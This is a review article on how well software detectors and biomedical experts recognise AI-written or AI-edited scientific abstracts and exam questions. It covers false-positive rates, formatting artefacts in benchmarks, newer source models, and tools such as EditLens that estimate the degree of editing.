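| Detector | Human-written | Generated by GPT-4o from the authors' points | Generated by GPT-4o from the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | 6.5 | 89.9 | 92.5 |
| Phrasly | 5.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Grammarly | 1.6 | 62.5 | 50.0 |

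The averages separate human from AI text well, but they don't give a false positive rate. An average of 6 could mean that every human introduction scored about 6, or that a few scored close to 100 and the rest zero. Cheng and colleagues also chose these three detectors because they passed the pilot, so the results probably overstate how well free detectors perform as a group.

The largest test of false alarms on scientific abstracts is in Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, a journal covering all the sciences.

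| Test | Detector | Texts from before ChatGPT | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Originality.AI | 60 trial abstracts, 1980s | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues | Originality.AI | 60 trial abstracts, early 2020 | 21.7% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Originality.AI | *JAMA Network Open* articles | 0% to 2.2% a month |
| Richard She | Pangram | 1,000 full papers, 2021 | 0% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 5,000 *PNAS* abstracts | 0.02% |

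The 95% confidence interval for the last result runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%, so Pangram's false positive rate on polished, published English is probably below about one in 1,000. The rate could differ for the unpublished manuscripts that journals would screen, because these have not yet been copy-edited.

### How much AI text do detectors miss?

The leading commercial detectors now easily catch AI text written from a plain prompt. Epoch AI asked three models to write scientific passages on given topics, and Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each missed at most one of the 99. When the models imitated a specific author's style, the three detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the scientific passages, more than for fiction or blogs. The scientific writers in this test came from the preprint server arXiv, where biomedical papers are uncommon.

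*DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) also gave models a human-written example to follow. Across six kinds of text, Pangram had the best average AUROC of nine detectors, at 0.96, and Binoculars averaged 0.93. On a stricter measure, which covers only false positive rates up to 5% and true positive rates of at least 50%, Pangram averaged 0.76 and Binoculars 0.51. Binoculars scored below 0.30 on that measure for arXiv abstracts.

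The abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's study were harder to detect. Each of 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduced a human abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. The result falls between AI-generated and AI-edited text, because the wording came from the model and the content from a human abstract. Pangram missed about 32% of these rewrites overall, even though the study counted a label of "AI-assisted" as a correct detection.

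| Field of the original abstract | Papers | Rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| Health sciences | 40 | 45.2% |
| Life sciences | 85 | 33.4% |
| Physical sciences | 185 | 31.4% |
| Social sciences | 90 | 26.5% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that a modern trained detector has more trouble with medical abstracts than with others. The models had the same instructions and word limit in every field, so length is unlikely to explain much of the difference. But the health sciences figure comes from only 40 papers, each rewritten 23 times, so the gap could shrink considerably in a larger sample.

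Pangram's miss rate depended more on the source model than on the field. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026. The miss rate did not rise steadily with newer models. The low rate for GPT-5 is consistent with the perfect score for ChatGPT 5 in Richard She's study, so the two tests are less contradictory than their overall results suggest.

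Pangram Labs retired the version in this test, 3.3.2, on September 30, 2026. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the newer Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents and flagged no human-written ones. That result comes from different documents, so it does not show whether Pangram 4.1 would detect Muse-Glimmer's abstracts.

Detectors are harder to test on real papers because nobody knows exactly how much AI text the papers contain. In fifteen of the *JAMA Network Open* articles, the authors disclosed using a language model for writing, and Originality.AI flagged six of these articles. The other nine are not necessarily errors because, as Wolfrath and colleagues point out, the authors may have used the model for less than 10% of the text, which is the software's limit.

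### Training detectors on scientific abstracts

Researchers have also built detectors specifically for scientific or biomedical writing. In 2022 Rodriguez and colleagues adapted a detector trained on physics papers to biomedicine. It needed only a few hundred labelled examples to get good results, although the AI text came from GPT-2, which is now very old. The developers of xFakeSci, a later detector, compared the word pairs in ChatGPT's articles with those in PubMed abstracts. *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)* describes a classifier for the introductions of papers in ten journals and applies it to 500 introductions per journal from around January 2024.

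Adapting a detector to a new subject is therefore possible with modest effort, but keeping up with new source models is harder. Nakajima and Mizuno fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers on human abstracts and AI rewrites, and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. A classifier typically caught 99.9% of rewrites from the model version it was trained on. Four public detectors without this training, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites.

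A journal usually has to judge text from a new model before anyone has collected training examples from it. The researchers simulated this by training the classifier only on earlier versions from the same company. It caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

The failures were sudden and followed changes in vocabulary. The researchers measured these changes by comparing how often each word appeared in two models' rewrites, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and 1 when the two sets of texts share no words. A detector trained on one model's rewrites caught fewer of the other's when the divergence was larger (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer diverged most from their closest predecessors.

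Replacing old training data with new does not solve the problem, because authors continue to use older models and older papers remain in the literature. Classifiers trained on three of OpenAI's 2026 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions at once:

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
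| Run 23 separate classifiers and flag a text if any one of them does | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| Train one classifier on rewrites from all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |

Each of the 23 classifiers has a false positive rate of about 1%. If their errors were independent, about 21% of human abstracts (1 − 0.99²³) would be flagged by at least one. The actual figure is lower, at one in eight, because the classifiers often flag the same abstracts, but that is still far too many for a journal. Raising the thresholds reduced the combined false positive rate to that of the single classifier, but the 23 classifiers then missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Both methods worked well for most other versions.

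### Can near-perfect benchmark scores be believed?

Patrick Traynor and colleagues used computer-security papers to study whether current detectors are good enough to judge the scientific literature, and concluded that the tools could not reliably support claims about widespread AI use, according to the University of Florida (2026). Low error rates in a test are also weak evidence that a detector works if the human and AI texts differ for reasons unrelated to who wrote them.

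Formatting is the clearest example. On three collections of arXiv abstracts, Voznyuk and Grabovoy separated human from AI text with an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.997 using only line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. The human abstracts still had their original line breaks, about every 76 characters. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space but only 2% of the AI abstracts did, so a rule that looks only for two spaces in a row is 99% accurate there.

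This shows that a detector could exploit formatting, but not that any detector does. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of AI-written texts and left the words alone:

1. They measured the line lengths, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes in each collection's human texts, and separately in its AI texts.
2. They removed this formatting from an AI text and applied the human pattern, checking that every letter and digit stayed the same.
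3. As a control, they applied the AI pattern to another copy of the same text.
4. They counted how often the human pattern changed a correct "AI" verdict to "human", and subtracted the changes that the control produced.

On the arXiv abstracts, the human pattern reversed 42% to 58% of one public ChatGPT detector's correct verdicts, after subtracting the control. The paper's abstract says 20% to 27% were reversed, but its detailed results show that those numbers are the average drop in the detector's score over all AI texts, which was 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

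A set of paper introductions provided a check, because its AI texts sometimes had line breaks and its human texts had none. As expected, the effect reversed, and the AI texts' line-break pattern shifted the detector's verdicts toward "human". RADAR, another detector, trained to withstand paraphrasing, hardly responded to formatting on the arXiv abstracts.

The flaw also makes it hard to compare classifiers. RoBERTa keeps line breaks when it splits text into tokens, while DeBERTa, a similar language model, discards them. On the arXiv collections, RoBERTa's macro-F1 (a score that balances errors on both classes, where 1.0 is perfect) was at least 0.995, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for DeBERTa. But when RoBERTa was trained on arXiv abstracts and tested on four other collections, it scored 0.333, the same as if it had given every text the same label. Standardising the formatting before training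 raised this to 0.652.

The study's ten collections contain abstracts, introductions and peer reviews, mainly from computer science and physics, and none is biomedical. Biomedical benchmarks could have the same flaw if their human texts come from PDFs and their AI texts come straight from a model, but this would need to be checked.

Abstracts with clean formatting can still be easy to classify. In two sources, GPABench2 and CHEAT, the four formatting features barely separated human from AI abstracts (AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55), but a simple classifier based on words and word pairs separated them almost perfectly. This reflects a real difference in style, partly in average word length. However, all the AI abstracts came from ChatGPT, and a detector that learns ChatGPT's vocabulary may fail on models that write differently, as happened with GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer.

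Formatting may have affected the tests of Pangram too. Richard She removed citations and formatting errors from the published papers, but does not say whether the chatbots' sections were cleaned in the same way. The human *PNAS* abstracts had straight quotation marks and plain-text symbols such as CO(2), while the rewrites kept the models' typography. Nakajima and Mizuno standardised the typography for their own classifiers but sent the texts to Pangram unchanged. This difference would normally help a detector, so it cannot easily explain Pangram's many misses. It might have helped keep the false positive rate low, if Pangram treats plain-text symbols as a sign of human writing.

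Converting PDFs can also make human writing look AI-written. *SnapJudge* notes that text-recognition software sometimes inserts symbols common in AI writing into human text. A detector then needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, so it catches less AI text. The finding concerns mathematical papers, but biomedical papers with many formulas, units and Greek letters could have similar problems.

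Choosing the threshold after seeing the test data can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram made almost no errors on news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. In their main analysis, they chose the best threshold for each kind of text using the same passages they then scored. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.000 for novels. They tested no scientific writing, and their results offer little guidance on which threshold a medical journal should use.

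### What a sound biomedical test would control

A convincing test would use human abstracts from shortly before ChatGPT's release, so that they resemble current ones in style and structure. It would include papers by authors from many countries and, if possible, manuscripts from before copy-editing. As in Richard She's study, a model would be given each paper without its abstract and write a new one, so that both versions report the same patients, doses and results. The test would score AI-edited abstracts separately.

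All texts would then go through the same conversion to plain text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's four-feature classifier should do no better than guessing on the converted texts, which would be easy to check. The texts in each pair should also have the same length and headings.

Researchers should fix the threshold in advance, using papers that appear nowhere else in the test. They should include text from at least one model newer than the detector's last update and report results for each model separately, because an average over 23 models can look good even if the detector misses four in five texts from one of them. A test with 3,000 human abstracts could support a claimed false positive rate of 0.1% only if the detector flagged none of them. To make the same claim for a subgroup, such as authors writing in a second language, researchers would need another 3,000 abstracts from that group.

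## Can biomedical experts recognise AI-written abstracts and questions?

Most biomedical experts can't reliably recognise AI-written abstracts or questions from the text alone. Their accuracy on early ChatGPT abstracts ranges from worse than chance to over 90%. In the newest tests, which used models from 2025 and 2026, doctors' accuracy was close to chance on both abstracts and exam questions.

As with software, the share of AI texts that readers catch means little without the share of human texts that they wrongly flag.

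### Abstracts from early versions of ChatGPT

The first well-known test was in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write its own version of each from the title and the journal's name. Four members of the research team, who regularly read scientific abstracts, judged 25 abstracts each.

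Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, used nearly the same prompt for papers on spine surgery. Eight spine surgeons each judged 30 abstracts. All had more than ten years' experience and reviewed papers for journals.

In *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues (2023) gave the same 21 abstracts, 11 of them written by ChatGPT, to three orthopaedic residents, three professors and one doctor from another field.

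| Study | Who or what judged the abstracts | AI abstracts caught | Human abstracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Four researchers | 68% | 14% |
| Gao and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 86% | 6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Eight spine surgeons | 48% | 44% |
| Kim and colleagues | ZeroGPT | 75% | 22% |
| Makiev and colleagues | Six orthopaedic surgeons | 26% | 58% |
| Makiev and colleagues | One doctor from another field | 73% | 20% |

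The software detected AI text better than the readers did in both studies that allow a direct comparison. OpenAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on the abstracts in the first study. Gao and colleagues chose its threshold after seeing the scores, which makes its error rates look better than they should. The detector's scores did not differ significantly between the AI abstracts that the readers caught and those they missed, so the readers and the software may have been responding to different features of the text.

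The spine surgeons flagged human abstracts almost as often as AI ones, so their verdicts were of little use. Kim and colleagues report an average accuracy of 53.8%, but their counts give 52.1% (125 of 240 judgements correct). They also state in their summary that the surgeons recognised 55.9% of the AI abstracts. The correct figure is 48.4% (62 of 128), and 55.9% is the share of the surgeons' "AI" verdicts that were right.

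The orthopaedic surgeons did worse than guessing. The residents were right in 22 of 63 judgements (35%) and the professors in 20 of 63 (32%). They tended to mistake ChatGPT's abstracts for human writing and the real ones for ChatGPT's. Since all six read the same 21 abstracts, a few misleading ones could account for much of this result.

The doctor from another field got 16 of 21 right (76%, 95% confidence interval about 53% to 92%). If all seven readers had been guessing, the chance that at least one of them would do this well is about 9%. This one person's score is therefore weak evidence that outsiders judge better than specialists.

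Two of the percentages in Makiev and colleagues' text are also wrong. The residents recognised 12 of 30 human abstracts, which is 40%, but the text gives 20%. The professors recognised 7 of 33 AI abstracts, which is 21%, but the text gives "7/23" and 30.4%. The overall percentages for the three groups match the counts.

Readers within one study can differ widely in accuracy. *Identification of dental related ChatGPT generated abstracts by senior and young academicians* (AL-Rawas, Abdul Qader and colleagues, 2025) tested four dental academics on 80 abstracts from dental journals and 80 that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote from the same titles. Each academic judged 40 abstracts, and they made between 3 and 18 mistakes. Experience does not explain the range, since one senior and one junior academic did significantly better than guessing while the other two did not. The best result came from a senior academic.

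The three detectors in the dental study varied too. GPTZero was 92.6% accurate, about the same as the best reader. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which had done well on the medical abstracts, gave low scores to 53 of the 80 AI abstracts. The choice of threshold may partly explain this, because Gao and colleagues had counted any score above 1.46% as a sign of AI.

### Readers who had read the paper

Experts did very well in one test where they knew the research. Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, had eight senior researchers read 30 basic research papers in full. A tool based on ChatGPT 3.5 had written a new abstract for each paper from its text. The experts were right in 224 of 240 judgements (93%). They made no mistakes on papers from *Nature*, whose abstracts have no headings, and were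 right 84% of the time on abstracts with four headings.

Knowing the paper probably helped the experts notice what an abstract left out or got wrong. In abstracts with headings, ChatGPT wrote less about the results and more about the conclusions than the human authors did. Three of its 30 abstracts reached a wrong conclusion. The AI abstracts were also of lower quality, with the experts rating them 4.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the real ones.

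The task may also have been easier. Each expert made one judgement per paper, which suggests they chose between its two abstracts. Gao and colleagues' readers were right 77% of the time on single abstracts. If readers' impressions of human and AI abstracts follow two bell curves of equal width, the same readers would be right about 86% of the time when picking the AI abstract from a pair. Peer reviewers have only one abstract to judge, although they also have the full paper.

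A high percentage of correct answers can also come from an unbalanced set of texts. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three experienced liver surgeons judged 14 short reviews, ten by AI tools and four by surgeons in training, and were right 79% of the time. Calling every review AI-written would have been right 71% of the time. Only 46% of the references in the AI reviews were in PubMed, while all of the trainees' references were, so looking up the references might have been more useful than judging the prose.

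### Abstracts from newer models

Urologists did little better than guessing on abstracts that three chatbots wrote in April 2026. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot the text of 15 urology papers without their titles or authors. The chatbots therefore had the real results to report, unlike ChatGPT in the tests that supplied only a title. Eight urologists, seven of them residents, read all 60 abstracts. The table leaves out the 3% of judgements where they were unsure.

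| Who wrote the abstract | Share of judgements that said "AI" |
|---|---|
| The paper's authors | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% |

The urologists could hardly tell Claude's abstracts from human ones. They did somewhat better with GPT-5.5's, perhaps because these contained about twice as many numbers as the others. Hack and colleagues report that the urologists recognised human abstracts more often than AI ones (62.4% against 49.3%). This difference doesn't show any skill at recognising human writing, because readers who lean towards answering "human" will be right more often on human texts.

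The urologists' confidence was a weak guide to their accuracy. They were right 49.8% of the time when they rated their confidence at four out of five, and 61% of the time when they rated it at five. They agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, so a second opinion would not have helped much either.

The experts may have been partly right about some of the human abstracts they labelled as AI-written. These abstracts appeared in 2025 or 2026, so their authors could have used a chatbot to edit them. The pattern of errors differs between specialties. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, 20 ear, nose and throat clinicians were right 44.7% of the time and mistook human abstracts for AI more often than they mistook AI abstracts for human ones.

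Familiarity with language models does not make people reliable at recognising AI-written abstracts either. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues recruited 69 people with expertise in machine learning, all of whom had used such models. Those who had to guess could not reliably tell whether a person had written a machine-learning abstract or the small model Llama 3.1 8B had generated or edited it, yet they were confident in their answers. Their guesses also influenced how clear and credible they found an abstract, so a mistaken suspicion can count against an honest author.

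Frequent use of language models may help more. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) reports that Russell and colleagues (2025) found that people who often write with these models are better at detecting AI-generated news. Frequent users know which text a model wrote, so they may learn its patterns in a way that a journal reviewer cannot. It is uncertain whether this applies to medical abstracts. Hack and colleagues asked the urologists how often they used language models but do not report accuracy by frequency of use.

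### Exam questions

Medical teachers are no better at recognising AI-written exam questions. In February 2023, Cheung, Lau and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 questions from textbook passages, while two experienced university teachers wrote another 50 from the same books (*ChatGPT versus human in generating medical graduate exam multiple choice questions*, 2023). Five medical educators, who also co-authored the study, judged all 100. Together they caught 50% of the AI questions and wrongly flagged 42% of the human ones.

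Two of the five show how misleading a catch rate can be:

| Assessor | AI questions caught | Human questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| B | 14 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| C | 33 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Assessor C caught more than twice as many AI questions as the other assessor, mainly because C was more willing to label any question as AI-written. Under the same bell-curve assumption, both assessors have an AUROC of about 0.6.

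A larger test with a newer model had a similar result. Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, gave 82 medical students and 46 physicians a mock exam in radiology and related fields, with 24 questions written by GPT-4o and 24 by human experts. On average, participants correctly identified a question's origin 49% of the time, and physicians did no better than students. Four expert raters did not agree on which questions were AI-written.

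In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues (2026) found that 27 nurse educators were right in 51.4% of their judgements on 50 questions. The study deserves less weight because its published text still contains drafting notes, such as "(CITE)" in place of a reference. Pharmacy students did about as well, at 53%, in *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions*.

AI-written exam questions are particularly hard to recognise because they are short and follow a fixed format, which leaves little room for a personal style. In the studies of physicians and nurse educators, experts had also screened and refined the AI questions before readers judged them, so the readers never saw the model's worst output.

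### What experts look for

Readers mention vagueness more than any other clue. Gao and colleagues' readers described the abstracts they suspected as superficial and vague, and the urologists in 2026 looked for generic wording and missing clinical detail. Looking for vagueness made sense when ChatGPT had only a title to work from, but a model given the full paper can be as specific as the paper's authors. The human urology abstracts contained 30 numbers on average, compared with 35 in Gemini's, 36 in Claude's and 66 in GPT-5.5's.

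Checking whether the numbers are plausible doesn't help much either. ChatGPT invented the data in Gao and colleagues' study, but its patient counts correlated with those of the real studies (0.76 on a logarithmic scale). It had evidently learned that studies of hypertension recruit far more patients than studies of rare diseases. In the spine surgery test, the correlation was about 0.95 for both chatbots. About a third of those AI abstracts reached a conclusion that did not match the real one, and the surgeons still could not pick out the AI abstracts. Specialists would need the paper's data to check whether a believable finding is true.

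Makiev and colleagues suggest that specialists may miss clues in the writing because they focus on the medical content. In interviews, the orthopaedic professors said they had concentrated on the general context and on whether the conclusion was useful in practice, while the residents had looked mainly for repetitive language. The doctor from another field, who had a special interest in statistics, took mistakes in the presentation of results as a sign of a human author and flawless statistics as a sign of AI. Only one reader used this statistical approach, so the study can't show that it works.

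In a more direct test, *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, Maier and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 medical professionals with 13 humanities scholars, who study texts for a living. Participants read pairs of German texts on medical topics, one written by a medical student and the other by ChatGPT 3.5. The medical experts picked out the AI text in 31 of 43 pairs (72%) and the humanities scholars in 17 of 26 (65%). The difference is not statistically significant, and familiarity with a text's topic did not improve accuracy. However, the margin of error on the difference is about 23 percentage points, so the study was too small to rule out a useful advantage from medical knowledge.

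## What happens when AI edits a text that a person wrote?

Detectors often flag text that a person wrote and a language model then polished. In one recent test, Pangram flagged 64% of older abstracts after a model had rewritten them, and none of the originals. It is hard to say whether those flags are errors, because the model chose much of the wording but the research and the claims belong to the authors.

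Newer detectors avoid some of this difficulty by estimating how much a model edited the text. The best ones also seem to have lost most of the bias against non-native English writers that researchers found in 2023. Detectors may still flag non-native authors more often, because these authors have more reason to use a model for language help.

### Why a yes-or-no answer breaks down

People ask chatbots to edit text more often than to write it from scratch. In an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, about two-thirds of the writing requests concerned text that the user had supplied. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a reason to stop treating detection as a choice between human and AI.

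If a researcher writes the methods and a model writes the discussion, each sentence has one author, and a detector can look for the point where the author changes. There is no such point if the model paraphrases a discussion that the researcher wrote. Thai and colleagues point out that even if the model replaced every word with a synonym, the researcher and the model would both have contributed to every sentence.

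Translation is an extreme case of AI editing. When a model translates a paper that a researcher drafted in Korean, the model writes all of the English prose, but the content is still the researcher's. *Frontier models need only one text* therefore treats who wrote the prose separately from who came up with the ideas. Its accuracy figures for Pangram 4.1 exclude texts with human ideas in AI prose, a category that includes translated papers. According to The Decoder, Pangram 3.0 classed translation as light assistance, along with spelling and grammar fixes.

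### From a grammar fix to a full rewrite

The table shows an invented sentence from a draft and four ways a model might edit it. The edit ratio is the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer of the two.

| Version | Sentence | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Patients who received the drug had less readmissions within 30 days than patients in control group. | 0 |
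| Grammar fix | Patients who received the drug had fewer readmissions within 30 days than patients in the control group. | 0.12 |
| Polish | Patients receiving the drug had fewer readmissions within 30 days than those in the control group. | 0.31 |
| Full rewrite | Treatment was associated with a lower rate of readmission at 30 days compared with control. | 0.88 |
| Rewrite with new claims | These findings suggest that treatment may substantially reduce the burden of early readmission in this vulnerable population. | 0.94 |

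An editor would probably accept the first three edits and object to the last, which adds a large effect and a vulnerable population that were not in the original text. The edit ratio is nearly the same for the last two versions because it counts changed words without accounting for their meaning.

Edited text also differs from generated text in kind, not only in degree. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) used the edit ratio in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, which compared about 273,000 edited versions of 1,000 human texts, a fifth of them arXiv abstracts, with texts that models had generated from scratch.

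Generated texts had a much more varied vocabulary than human ones and higher entropy, which here measures how evenly a text spreads its word use. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied, and it lowered entropy. Lexical density, usually defined as the share of words that carry content, was the clearest sign of editing but contributed little to identifying generated text. A detector trained on generated text but not on edited text may therefore rely on the wrong features in an edited abstract.

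### The PeerJ study of polished abstracts

In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (*PeerJ Computer Science*), Pratama (2025) tested detection tools on AI-generated and AI-polished versions of the same abstracts. The 72 originals, none of them biomedical, were all published by 2021, before ChatGPT. They came from journals in technology and engineering, the social sciences, and educational technology (which Pratama classes as interdisciplinary).

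Half of the abstracts came from authors at institutions in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK or the US, whom Pratama counted as native English speakers. The other half came from authors working in countries where English is neither an official language nor spoken by most people. The country where an author works is a rough guide to their first language, since many researchers at American universities grew up speaking something else.

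In the first experiment, ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental each generated an abstract from every title and journal name. Pratama then ran all 216 texts through three free services: GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a website called DetectGPT, which is not the research method of the same name by Mitchell and colleagues. Each cell gives the share of human abstracts flagged as AI-written, followed by the share of AI abstracts missed.

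| Abstracts | GPTZero | ZeroGPT | DetectGPT website |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% / 2.8% | 16.7% / 45.1% | 31.9% / 52.1% |
| Technology and engineering | 0% / 2.1% | 12.5% / 52.1% | 41.7% / 43.8% |
| Social sciences | 0% / 4.2% | 12.5% / 43.8% | 12.5% / 47.9% |
| Interdisciplinary | 0% / 2.1% | 25.0% / 39.6% | 41.7% / 64.6% |
| Native authors | 0% / 1.4% | 19.4% / 43.1% | 27.8% / 48.6% |
| Non-native authors | 0% / 4.2% | 13.9% / 47.2% | 36.1% / 55.6% |

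Two of GPTZero's figures in the table have been corrected. The paper gives GPTZero's miss rates as 2.8% for native and 8.3% for non-native authors, but the accuracy figures imply one and three misses out of 72. GPTZero's overall accuracy should be 98.1%, not the reported 97.2%.

GPTZero did very well in this experiment. ZeroGPT was right 64% of the time and the DetectGPT website 55%, both worse than the 67% that labelling every abstract as AI-written would have achieved. Forty-four percent of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one of the three services, so an editor who keeps trying detectors until one flags the text will suspect many honest authors.

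The first experiment shows no consistent bias by first language. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged two more native than non-native authors, while the DetectGPT website wrongly flagged three more non-native than native authors.

In the second experiment, Pratama asked the same two models to improve the clarity and readability of each original abstract. A polished abstract has no correct AI percentage, so Pratama looked at how high the scores were and how often a service scored one as 0% or 100% AI.

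| Polished abstracts | GPTZero | ZeroGPT | DetectGPT website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI score | 38% | 21% | 52% |
| Scored 0% AI | 3.5% | 58.3% | 44.4% |
| Scored 100% AI | 18.1% | 2.1% | 34.0% |
| – native authors | 11.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% |
| – non-native authors | 25.0% | 2.8% | 34.7% |
| – technology and engineering | 16.7% | 0% | 41.7% |
| – social sciences | 12.5% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| – interdisciplinary | 25.0% | 0% | 31.3% |
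| – polished by ChatGPT o1 | 8.3% | 0% | 22.2% |
| – polished by Gemini 2.0 Pro | 27.8% | 4.2% | 45.8% |

GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts, but it classified a quarter of the non-native authors' AI-polished abstracts as entirely AI-written, compared with a ninth of the native authors'. Its average scores for the polished abstracts were 45% for non-native authors and 31% for native authors, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.036). Pratama concludes that GPTZero is biased against non-native authors.

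The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The significance test treats the 144 polished abstracts as independent, although each original appears twice. The other two services showed no significant difference. The models may also have changed more in the non-native authors' abstracts because there was more to improve, in which case GPTZero's higher scores for those abstracts would be correct. Comparing the two groups' edit ratios would settle this, but Pratama does not report how much the models changed.

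The choice of model affected detection scores more than the authors' first language did. GPTZero gave a 100% score more than three times as often to abstracts polished by Gemini as to those polished by ChatGPT, so two authors who asked for the same help could get very different scores. Scores differed significantly by discipline only for ZeroGPT, which averaged 11% for technology and engineering abstracts and 32% for interdisciplinary ones.

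### More editing, more flags

Newer detectors respond more strongly to polishing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash make three new versions of 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. These are the shares that scored at least 0.5 among the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015:

| Version | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
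|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Rewritten with the full article as context | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Written anew from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Karr and colleagues describe the rewriting from the abstract alone as light editing of the kind that guidelines allow, but their instruction went further. They told the model to make at least some changes, improve the prose and make it sound more human, so the 64% is weak evidence about authors who only had the grammar corrected.

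Chemistry is the closest of the four subjects to biomedicine. Among chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% of the published versions and 74% of the rewritten ones. In theology, it flagged 27% of the recent published versions, probably because many of the recent authors had used a model. It flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged a quarter of all human-written ones.

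Pangram could separate the older originals from their rewrites better than its results at a threshold of 0.5 suggest. Its AUROC on that task was 0.98, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the rewrites with few false alarms. A journal that wants to ignore polishing would need a higher threshold.

### Estimating the degree of editing

EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built at Pangram Labs and two universities, returns a score from 0 for human text to 1 for fully generated text. They trained it in three steps:

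1. They had language models edit human texts using a list of 303 instructions, from small corrections to complete rewrites.
2. They measured how far each edit had moved the text. One measure was the cosine distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
3. They trained a language model to predict this distance from the edited text alone, since an editor or teacher seldom has the original draft.

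An edited text counted as human writing if its distance from the original was less than 0.03, because no one could expect to detect a change as small as an added comma. Three people who knew AI writing well judged which text in each pair of edited texts had more AI editing, and their judgements agreed reasonably well with the distances.

Thai and colleagues then asked several detectors to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. As before, an F1 of 1.0 is perfect.

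| Detector | Accuracy on all three classes | F1 on AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 48.5% | 0.37 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.6% | 0.61 |
| Pangram (2025) | 73.0% | 0.43 |
| GPTZero | 74.7% | 0.51 |
| EditLens | 90.2% | 0.87 |

EditLens was tested on text from the same sources as its training data (reviews, stories, news and educational web pages), which gave it an advantage. It did slightly worse on emails and on text from a model that was not used in its training. It could also be less accurate on medical abstracts.

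It also ranked common editing commands sensibly. Thai and colleagues ran 197 human-written texts through the writing assistant Grammarly. The command "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

An abstract with an EditLens score of 0.5 might be a researcher's draft that a model heavily edited or a chatbot's draft that a person heavily corrected. Editing human text with a model raised the score by 0.38 on average, and when human experts edited AI-generated text, the score fell by 0.33.

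Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separate how widely a model edited a text from how strongly. Their detector estimates, for every word, the chance that a model edited it and the size of the change. The total is

*S* = *Q* × *M*

where *Q* is the share of words affected and *M* is the average size of the change to those words, from 0 to 1. If a model lightly adjusts 80% of an abstract's words (*M* = 0.25), *S* is 0.2. If it leaves the authors' text alone and adds a new closing sentence that makes up 20% of the abstract (*M* = 1), *S* is also 0.2. A journal would want to know about the added sentence, which a single score for the whole text would not reveal.

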